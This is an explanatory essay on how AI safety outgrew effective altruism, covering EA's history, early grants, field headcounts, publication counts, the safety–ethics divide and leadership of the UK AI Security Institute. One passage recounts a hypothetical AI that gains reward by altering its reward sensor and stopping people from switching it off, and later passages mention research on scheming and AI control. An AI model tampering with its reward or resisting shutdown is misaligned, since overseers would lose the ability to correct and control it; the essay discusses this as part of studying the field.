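# How AI safety grew beyond effective altruism, and whether effective altruism still adds something distinctive

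## Where AI safety came from and what is now disputed

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out what helps others most, and then try to do it. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on AI systems as well as governance, meaning the laws, company policies and international agreements that constrain how people build and use them. People with links to EA did or paid for much of the early work on catastrophic risk from AI. Governments, universities and AI companies now also employ safety staff, many of them without such links. People inside and outside the movement disagree about what EA still contributes.

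### Effective altruism and the long-term future

*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes four principles that hold it together. Scope sensitivity means letting the size of a benefit guide the choice, since one use of money can do a hundred times as much good as another. Impartiality means not favoring people because they live nearby or resemble the giver, so farm animals and people not yet born also count. The other two are a "scout mindset", or willingness to change one's mind in light of the evidence, and an acceptance that money spent on one problem cannot go to another.

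People in the movement use these principles to choose a cause area, their term for a broad problem to work on. They ask how large the problem is, how much difference extra effort would make, and how few others already work on it. According to *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a companion page, they often choose global health, animal welfare or global catastrophic risks such as AI.

Effective altruism began in charity. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who would ruin a suit to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give up luxuries to save distant children from poverty and disease. Arguments like this inspired Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, who launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young in November 2009. Its members pledge part of their income to effective charities. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*,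 64 people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, had set up GiveWell in 2007 to research which charities achieve most. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill dates the name "effective altruism" to 3 December 2011, when seventeen people chose it for an umbrella charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

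Longtermism, the view that protecting and improving the far future is a key moral priority, drew part of the movement towards AI. Longtermists argue that future people matter as much as present ones, and that many more people may live in the future than have lived so far. An event that ended humanity would therefore be a much greater loss than the deaths it caused at the time, and even a small cut in the chance of such an event could outweigh a large and certain benefit today. Nick Bostrom, another Oxford philosopher, published an influential forerunner of this argument in 2003. The argument's weak point is that nobody can measure the chances involved. A donor interviewed for *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) called such figures "kind of like magic numbers".

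The older causes kept most of their support. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, 71% of respondents backed work on global poverty, while 54% backed at least one of the far future, AI risk and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). Respondents could choose several causes. By 2022, according to the EA Forum figures, longtermism and existential risk received 34.3% of EA funding.

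### What AI safety covers

Most of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task about as well as a skilled human, and any more capable systems that follow it. Karnofsky's May 2016 essay *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* distinguished the risk that authoritarians or terrorists misuse a powerful system from the risk of an accident, in which a system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly.

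His example starts with a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games by maximising the score. A more capable learner, free to act outside the game, might get more reward by altering the sensor that reports it, and then by preventing anyone from switching it off or repairing it. That behaviour correctly solves the mathematical problem the designers set, but it is probably not at all what they wanted. The alignment problem is the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

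Alignment is only part of the field. Taillandier and colleagues also include mathematical models of hypothetical superhuman systems and policy agendas for governing the most advanced models. The field's outer boundary is harder to define. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical scholarly study, commentators often set AI safety in opposition to AI ethics, whose researchers and activists stress the documented, present-day harms of AI systems. Any estimate of EA's share depends on where an analyst puts that boundary. If research on biased hiring software counts as AI safety, the field is larger and EA's share of it probably smaller than if only research on human extinction counts.

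### The first organisations and grants

Concern about dangerous AI is older than the EA name. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum on reasoning, cognitive bias and AI. Its readers formed the core of the rationalist community, which has always overlapped heavily with EA. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Ord worked there, and the institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller and brought the case for alignment research to general readers.

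EA added a way of ranking problems and, through one funder, money, though the money came slowly. In 2011 GiveWell formed a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, that became Open Philanthropy (since November 2025, Coefficient Giving). That same year Karnofsky declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He agreed that AI could threaten human existence, but he knew little about AI research, and few of the people he expected to know more endorsed the institute. Taillandier and colleagues trace his change of mind in 2015 to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and to Bostrom's book. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field held the relevant expertise, so the silence of established experts was much weaker evidence than he had supposed.

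By May 2016 Karnofsky saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He wrote that most of the few organisations working on AI risk had connections to the EA community, and that their staff overlapped little with experienced mainstream AI researchers. He wanted leading figures in machine learning to take leading roles, so the field's main EA funder hoped from the outset that it would grow beyond the movement.

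Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research, and a further $3.75 million over three years in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). In March 2017 it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and published the terms and its reasons at the time. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Its staff thought that if transformative AI arrived early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that only study risk.

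Much of this activity took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and, in shedding academia's baggage, perhaps lost some of its strengths. The movement's reputation suffered badly in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major EA donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

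### How separation became a question

Some people in the movement had already begun to doubt that newcomers needed EA to see the point of AI safety. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (x-risk means existential risk), AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that his disagreements with common EA moral views made almost no difference to what he should do. He thought introductions to EA relied too heavily on contested philosophy.

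Zabel (2023) developed the point in *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she wrote in July 2022 and published the following June. She led the Open Philanthropy team whose job was to enlarge the longtermist part of the movement, so her argument challenged the premise of her own programme. Many of her colleagues had reached AI risk in stages: they wanted to help others as much as possible, came to believe that the far future matters enormously, and concluded that AI endangered it. Zabel thought that others could skip most of these steps, because if AI might soon kill everyone, even a person who cares only about family and friends has reason enough to act. She doubted that her colleagues, if they lost their memories and saw the evidence afresh, would choose EA and longtermism as the best way to bring other people in.

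She also had practical reasons. AI had visibly advanced since 2012, more credible people had voiced concern, and the philosophical framing put some able people off. She also found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA while expecting them to end up working on one particular problem. She proposed a medium-sized shift of recruiting effort for a few years, with the EA route kept open. She herself raised the main evidence against the proposal, which was that she knew of relatively few people whom the plain argument from existential risk had led to work full time on AI or biological risk, though she thought this less true by 2023.

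In the replies, a commenter called OllieBase mostly agreed with Zabel, but pointed out that if the movement had settled on a fixed message in the early 2010s, that message would have been about giving to effective charities, and members might have taken much longer to reach AI. Jelle Donders added that people who search for the most valuable problem will work on AI for as long as it is that problem, while people recruited for AI alone may not notice when it stops being the most valuable. Both commenters defend EA as a method for finding what others have missed, which does not require it to be the best recruiter for AI safety.

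Tom Barnes (September 2023), in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, diagrammed the relationship before and after about 2022 and asked whether EA should keep enlarging the AI safety field or become distinct from it. He tentatively preferred that the two expand separately rather than further into each other, with AI safety spreading among machine learning researchers and EA spreading into other causes as a movement in its own right. He hoped for something like EA's position in global health, a field that exists without it. One reader put EA's global health spending in 2021 at $400 million, well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health. Another observed that global health and animal welfare were causes before EA existed, whereas AI safety developed within it. A third quoted MacAskill, who feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA" and wanted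 it to have its own movement. MacAskill has since proposed a "third way" in which EA neither fades nor retreats to its older causes.

In November, Barnes (2023) noted in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that EA organisations increasingly justified their work directly by global catastrophic risks (GCRs) rather than through longtermism. Open Philanthropy had already renamed its "EA Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building". Barnes was mildly against the shift. He expected it to attract resources, but also to somewhat harm longtermist work unrelated to catastrophes and the quality of reasoning in the community.

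### Two questions and four kinds of tie

These exchanges mix two questions that need different evidence. Whether AI safety has outgrown EA depends on EA's share of the field's people, organisations, money and papers. Headcounts cannot settle the second question, which is whether people shaped by EA still contribute ideas or choices that the rest of the field would not supply (the distinctiveness claim).

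Suppose that 60 of a field's 100 researchers belong to a movement, and that ten years later 100 of 1,000 do. The movement's share has dropped from 60% to 10%, but if those 100 people opened seven of the field's ten newest lines of research, and nobody else was about to, the field still depends on the movement for ideas. If the movement had instead kept its 60% share, but its 600 members worked on the same problems in the same way as everyone else, it would dominate the field and add nothing distinctive. Zabel's argument bears mainly on the movement's share of the field, since it concerns who will join. OllieBase's reply bears on whether the movement adds something distinctive.

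Both questions also depend on who counts as an effective altruist. EA has no membership, and a person or organisation can have a connection to it, an EA tie, of four kinds:

- Self-description: people call themselves effective altruists, or an organisation describes itself as part of the movement.
- Community participation: people attend EA conferences, belong to a local group, write on the EA Forum or take career advice from an EA organisation.
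- Funding: a donor linked to EA pays for the salary, the training or the project.
- Shared values: people hold ideas common in the movement, such as weighing problems by their scale, without belonging to it. This is the weakest tie.

People often have one tie to effective altruism without the others. A doctoral student in machine learning may live on an Open Philanthropy grant and have no interest in the movement, while a civil servant who ranks risks by their scale may never have met an effective altruist. *Effective altruism in depth* says that anyone who applies the movement's principles to find better ways of helping "is participating in effective altruism", which would make the civil servant a participant. Going by self-description would count fewer people, because the label has become a liability. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains that some people in AI safety have gone from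 not mentioning EA to disparaging it, even though their views on AI came from it.

Whether Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had ties to EA depends on the measure used. In March 2017 he was a researcher at OpenAI, which had just secured its $30 million. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was also one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. He therefore had a funding tie through his employer. He probably also had a tie through community participation, although advising a funder and sharing a house with its director are only indirect signs. He has no tie by self-description. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither sibling has identified as an effective altruist, despite deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff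 and funders.

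## Counts of people, organisations and papers

Working out EA's share of AI safety requires an estimate of how many people work in the field. The most detailed public estimates are Stephen McAleese's, from 2022 and September 2025. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, where two half-time workers count as one), up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 do technical research, and the other 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy.

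### How the headcount works

McAleese searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations that work on AI safety, and visited their websites. He then made what he describes as an intuitive guess at each one's number of full-time equivalents, using its staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications. At the large AI companies he counted only teams that work full time on safety or on interpretability, the study of how a model produces its outputs, which gave 30 people at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. His technical list has about 70 organisations and his non-technical list has 49.

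An increase from 400 to 1,100 is a factor of 2.75 over three years. The cube root of 2.75 is 1.40, so the field grew by about 40% a year. McAleese also fitted a curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025, and that curve rises by only 21% a year. The rate depends heavily on which figures go in:

| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All FTEs, 2022 count against 2025 count | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
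| Non-technical FTEs, 2022 count against 2025 count | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Technical FTEs, 2022 count against 2025 count | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Technical FTEs, 2022 to 2025, using only the 2025 list | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Technical FTEs, curve fitted to 2010–2025 | | | 21% |

Most of the gap between 40% and 21% comes from non-technical work, which the fitted curve leaves out. Some of the fivefold growth in non-technical work is real. The European AI Office, with 50 people on the list, opened in 2024, and more than 300 researchers now use the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022. But the 2025 list also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which together have 48 FTEs. All three existed in 2022 but were left out of the earlier count, so comparing the two totals overstates how fast the field grew.

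The fitted curve, by contrast, understates growth because it inflates the early years. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now, so his model gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, but the model showed about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high and suggested modelling each organisation as growing steadily from one person. If every organisation had stayed the same size since 2022, the 2025 list would imply 386 technical FTEs in 2022 and growth since then of only 16% a year. The true rate for technical work probably lies between 16% and 26%. However, the 2022 count also included about 80 researchers from outside the listed organisations and the 2025 count has no such group, which makes growth look slower.

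Readers also found a duplicate entry for one organisation, and removing it cut the number of active technical FTEs from 620 to 604. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions always raise the figures for past years. In 2022 his model estimated fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and in 2025 it estimated more than 100. The reader suggested that if this pattern held, the true number of technical FTEs would be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, or about 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that the change of model explained part of the revision, so the pattern is weaker evidence of an undercount than it looks. As of late April 2026, the field still had no reliable headcount for that year.

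### Who the headcount leaves out

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety more or less full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The researcher also noted that several Chinese groups were missing and put the centre's technical staff at 18, compared with McAleese's 10. Other figures seem too high. McAleese gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge 25 FTEs, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with the risks in question.

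McAleese's count includes few security researchers. The five organisations he files under "AI security" have 21 FTEs, about 3% of the technical total, although some groups under other headings do similar work. The count also leaves out people at AI companies who spend part of their time on safety or whose teams go by another name. Even so, the companies probably have few safety staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, thought they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

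Estimates for 2022 show how much the count depends on the definition. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, estimated the number of technical full-time equivalents in three ways. A database of AI safety organisations gave 196, and McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes, gave 267. A method that also estimated the relevant share of academic work, inside and outside computer science, gave 580, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848. Hilton took the geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product), which is about 310, did the same for governance to get about 110, and rounded the total to 400. He estimated that another 800 people worked in complementary roles such as support, but was very unsure of that figure. The field in 2022 therefore had about 350 people by the narrowest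 of these methods, 680 with academics, and 1,200 if the combined estimate includes complementary roles.

In Hilton's figures, the method that includes academics gives 2.2 times as many technical FTEs as McAleese's list. Applying that ratio to McAleese's 2025 figures would raise the number of technical FTEs from 604 to about 1,300, and the total for the whole field to about 1,800. This is only an illustration, because the ratio is three years old and the interval around Hilton's academic estimate is very wide. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, an online introduction, gives a compatible estimate, apparently from 80,000 Hours, that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI.

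Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that academics in neighbouring areas contribute at least as much to AI safety as EA's investment does, to within an order of magnitude. He reasoned that EA safety work is small even beside a single academic subfield, and that work on making today's systems safe overlaps with work on making future systems safe, so universities already do a good deal of what effective altruists thought nobody was doing. On current trends, he expected academia to dwarf EA's contribution eventually. He was confident that the academic contribution was notable, but not at all confident in his numbers. One reader replied that, over the previous ten years, they would much rather have had the contributions of EA safety researchers than those of everybody else. Both could be right, because Leech was estimating EA's share of the field and the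 reader was judging how distinctive its work was.

### Papers

Counting publications avoids some of these problems, because an analyst can classify a paper by its content and ignore the institution's name. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers ten academic venues and finds that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number roughly doubled every year. The share rose more slowly, about thirteenfold over the whole period, because the total number of accepted papers roughly tripled.

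A separate dataset gives almost the same share for 2025. It covers all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of the papers as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. Their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

The number of safety papers at these three conferences rose about fifteenfold, from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount only doubled. Even if safety organisations now submit more of their work to conferences, that could hardly account for the difference, so most of the new papers must come from people not on McAleese's list or from researchers who now describe work they were already doing as safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the safety literature, finds growth since 2016 and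 attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI systems. If that is right, much of the growth would probably have happened without a movement to encourage it.

The topics also differ from those on McAleese's list. About a quarter of the 2,328 papers concern adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults). Security researchers have long done this kind of work. Interpretability is the largest single topic, with 657 papers. Only nine papers concern AI control, the study of how to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its developers, and eight concern strategy and forecasting. A count of conference papers therefore gives little weight to some of the work most closely associated with EA-linked organisations. It may also understate how many people work on AI control,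 strategy and forecasting, since they may publish elsewhere.

Universities produce more AI safety research than companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares a group of academic institutions with a group of AI companies from January 2020 to March 2025. It splits credit for each paper by its authors' affiliations, so a university with three of a paper's four authors gets three quarters of a paper. The universities produced 438 papers on safety and reliability and the companies 255, but these made up 20% of the companies' papers on generative AI and only 14% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and wrote little about governance or risks that appear after release.

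### Whether AI ethics counts

Including AI ethics would change the count more than most of these adjustments. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both. Adding ethics would therefore roughly double the literature, and EA's share would fall by about half unless effective altruists also write many of the ethics papers.

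Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the set. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These two figures are probably lower because they also count work with authors who publish in both areas. The two camps are also further apart than chance would predict. Five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

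That gap is real but not huge, and Roytburg and Miller's claim that the field depends on a few go-betweens is less convincing. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but they still lie on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect everybody. 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both areas in their papers. The data cover only conferences, and co-authorship doesn't show whether the camps read and cite each other.

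The dispute behind the gap is partly about priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe critics of AI safety who argue that worry about unlikely catastrophes takes talent, money and attention from harms that already fall on marginalised people, and critics of AI ethics who answer that calls for justice are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build. *Whose Safety?* gives the first group some evidence. Safety grew thirteenfold as a share of papers while ethics grew slowly, and only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at four large machine learning conferences focused on race. These counts cannot show that safety took talent, money or attention from research on race, which might have stayed just as small if safety had never grown.

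The debate has more than two camps. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. McAleese's list covers both safety and ethics, since it includes AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on the present-day effects of AI on society.

### University labs

Fifteen of the active entries on McAleese's technical list are university research groups, which together have about 130 FTEs, a little over a fifth of the total. Several of their leaders had established careers in other parts of computer science. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. Dawn Song at Berkeley is best known for work on computer security, and Vincent Conitzer came from game theory, which he now applies to how AI systems interact with one another. Sharon Li at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied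 how to make machine learning models reliable on unfamiliar data. The list also includes Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, David Bau's interpretability group and a Stanford centre with 20 people.

No law school appears among the non-technical organisations, although many researchers who use the "AI governance" tag may be legal scholars. A count based on organisations misses law professors who write about liability for AI accidents, even those who write about little else.

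Academics were slow to take an interest. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most of them regarded alignment research as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She says safety is now extremely popular with students. University researchers may still have EA ties, since Coefficient Giving's grants for work on advanced AI also go to universities.

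### The complaint about insularity

Some academics think that the older safety community has cut itself off. Much of its work first appears on LessWrong or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where authors need the trust of existing members to join and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided the usual machine learning venues because everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore the published literature and reinvent existing methods.

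A more serious criticism is that a small group confirms its own expectations. One group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research fifty years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom expect AGI soon, wrote most of the scheming papers. They took the risk of scheming seriously but wanted better evidence. Shared funding could make the problem worse. According to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the EA community dominates the AI safety ecosystem.

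Defenders reply that conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science also has serious problems. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them now use ChatGPT to do the job that ICML has publicly condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers generally post their papers online before any review, so the safety community differs less from them than its critics suggest. The slowness of conferences is a good reason to publish early, but it does not answer the complaint about duplicated methods, since reading the existing literature takes much less than three months.

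The conference figures suggest that the complaint applies to a shrinking part of the field. They include only people who submitted their work to outside reviewers, so they leave out people who publish only on forums.

### Why the counts cannot give EA's share

None of these counts includes whether a person calls themselves an effective altruist or takes part in the movement. The closest substitute is in the dataset of 2,328 conference papers, which also includes whether a paper's authors belong to, or thank, one of a set list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available (16%) had one.

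The 16% is not EA's share, because the list includes Google DeepMind and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, where many staff have no connection to the movement. The search also covered only authors' affiliations and the start of the acknowledgements, so it could not detect an effective altruist at an ordinary university with an ordinary grant. Open Philanthropy's name appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5% of the total and twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. This funding is the only EA tie that the data record fairly directly.

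Dividing one published estimate by another doesn't give EA's share of the field either. McAleese's 2022 post cited a figure of about 450 highly engaged effective altruists working on AI safety in 2021. His own count of the whole field for 2022 was about 400, which would put EA's share above 100%. The larger figure presumably includes students, part-time workers and people in supporting roles, most of whom McAleese and Hilton left out.

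## Staffing of government AI institutes

Governments publish more about their AI safety staff than most employers do. Official biographies list senior officials' earlier employers, job notices list the requirements for a post, and budgets show its funding. If an EA donor supported one of those earlier employers, the official has a funding tie to effective altruism. These documents almost never show whether someone identifies as an effective altruist or takes part in the community, because applicants for government jobs don't have to state their views on moral philosophy. Someone who spent years in a local EA group can therefore have the same published career as someone who has never heard of the movement.

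### How the UK institute began

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI systems, often before their release, and researches ways to make them safer. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), former prime minister Rishi Sunak traced it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI was advancing at a pace that surprised even them. That year the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

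Sunak credited company chiefs and no effective altruists. As a politician recalling events three years later, he named the most famous people in the room and left out the advisers who had done the preparatory work. One of the three company chiefs, Dario Amodei, had indirect ties to the movement. In September 2023 the taskforce announced an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, an American alignment researcher whom reporters would soon link to effective altruism. The board also included the director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, so national security was represented in the project before the institute existed.

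The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year, out of a total that the New York Times put at £360 million. At the newspaper's exchange rate, the annual sum is about $88 million, roughly nine times the $10 million that its American counterpart was due to receive in 2026. *Director AISI*, a job notice the institute published in June 2026, lists about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. A month earlier, the New York Times had reported roughly 100 employees, probably counting only the technical team. That team is larger than the safety teams McAleese counted at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, though the comparison somewhat favours the institute because its technical staff include software engineers.

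### Where its leaders came from

The table gives the careers of eight people who have held senior posts. The founding director's entry is based on his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, and his successor's on *Interim Director*. Henry de Zoete's is based on Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* and Trendall (2026), *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. Nate Burnikell's is based on the government biography *Nate Burnikell*, and Jade Leung's on BusinessCloud.

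| Person | Post at the institute | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Co-founder and chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur, early backer of Anthropic |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, until 2025 | Institute for Government, civil service work on Brexit, Covid taskforce, prime minister's private office |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–2026 | GCHQ, where he was chief AI officer |
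| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Special adviser to the education secretary, Vote Leave campaign, start-up founder, Sunak's AI adviser |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since August 2026 | Civil service trainee scheme, Covid taskforce, Homes for Ukraine, head of safety at the AI taskforce |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer until September 2026, then vice-chair | Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI |
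| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | University of Oxford, Google DeepMind |

The directors came up through government, politics and intelligence, while the technical leaders came from AI companies and Oxford. The 2026 job notice made this division formal. A director runs policy, national security and operations, a chief research officer runs the science, and the two lead the institute as equals. The director's post offered £100,000 to £162,500, less than the £230,000 to £240,000 offered in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice.

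Leung's career includes the clearest funding tie. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and led its research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. The centre began inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Irving has a weaker tie, since he worked at OpenAI while Open Philanthropy's $30 million was supporting it. Their views on effective altruism cannot be inferred from these ties.

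Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The sale cost him a great deal, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. The New York Times could report the sale because officials have to deal with their shareholdings, but no comparable rule obliges them to disclose a belief in longtermism.

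The public knows much less about the rest of the staff. The institute says its technical staff have experience in industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories, and its policy and operations staff come from No 10, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. It gives no number for any of these groups. Estimating how many came from EA-funded nonprofits would therefore require searching individual careers, and even that would show only where people had worked.

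People also leave the AI Security Institute quickly, and some employees call their time there a "tour of duty". UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont went back to GCHQ after about a year. Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* announced that Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist who had seen the institute grow from dozens to hundreds of staff in two years, had left to run a nonprofit. A list of staff at a single date leaves out much of this movement between government and the organisations around it.

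### What the state requires of recruits

British civil servants are normally hired through open competition. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates this hiring, that the process was too slow for specialists who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it began approving whole classes of exceptions to open competition, which the law allows where the needs of the civil service justify them. The institute could then hire a small number of people within set limits, provided it put them through several technical and behavioural interviews and reported on the results. The Commission later enlarged the scheme and extended it to other organisations.

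In principle, an arrangement like this could help a close-knit community hire its own members. The Commission has safeguards that make this harder, and it publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (a senior civil service grade) and above. But an interview panel checks skill and conduct, so it would not favour or screen out effective altruists unless its members chose to.

Nationality and security rules affect the mix of staff more directly. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Some posts also require security clearance, and for one programme management job the institute expected applicants to have lived in the UK for the previous five years. These conditions exclude many people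 who trained in the safety community around San Francisco. For a job supporting ministers, the institute wanted a "seasoned Whitehall operator", and alignment research fellowships don't provide that experience.

Pay probably affects who applies as well. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, and the New York Times reported that many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. People who accept such a gap must care about something other than salary. Some may be effective altruists, but others may want to serve their country or gain government experience that helps them get their next job.

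### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In his statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. Their work focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which other parts of his department handled. Kyle announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and closer cooperation with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

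Others thought the institute had changed course. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that the new remit excluded bias, copyright and freedom of speech, and noted a protest by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. When Beaumont arrived from GCHQ that autumn, MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described the appointment as a shift from safety towards security and defence. But Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* said it appeared to reinforce an existing focus on national security.

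On catastrophic risk, Kyle's version fits the evidence better. GCHQ's director had advised the taskforce from 2023, and Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Bengio, on the possibility of danger from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute's list of research areas still includes alignment and control alongside cyber misuse, and in October 2026 it listed vacancies in alignment, red-teaming, cyber, chemical and biological risk, and human influence. The renaming mainly moved questions of bias outside the institute's remit, and many people in AI safety had always considered those questions outside their field. That brought the remit closer to the priorities common among effective altruists, although it also added fraud and child abuse, in which they had shown little interest.

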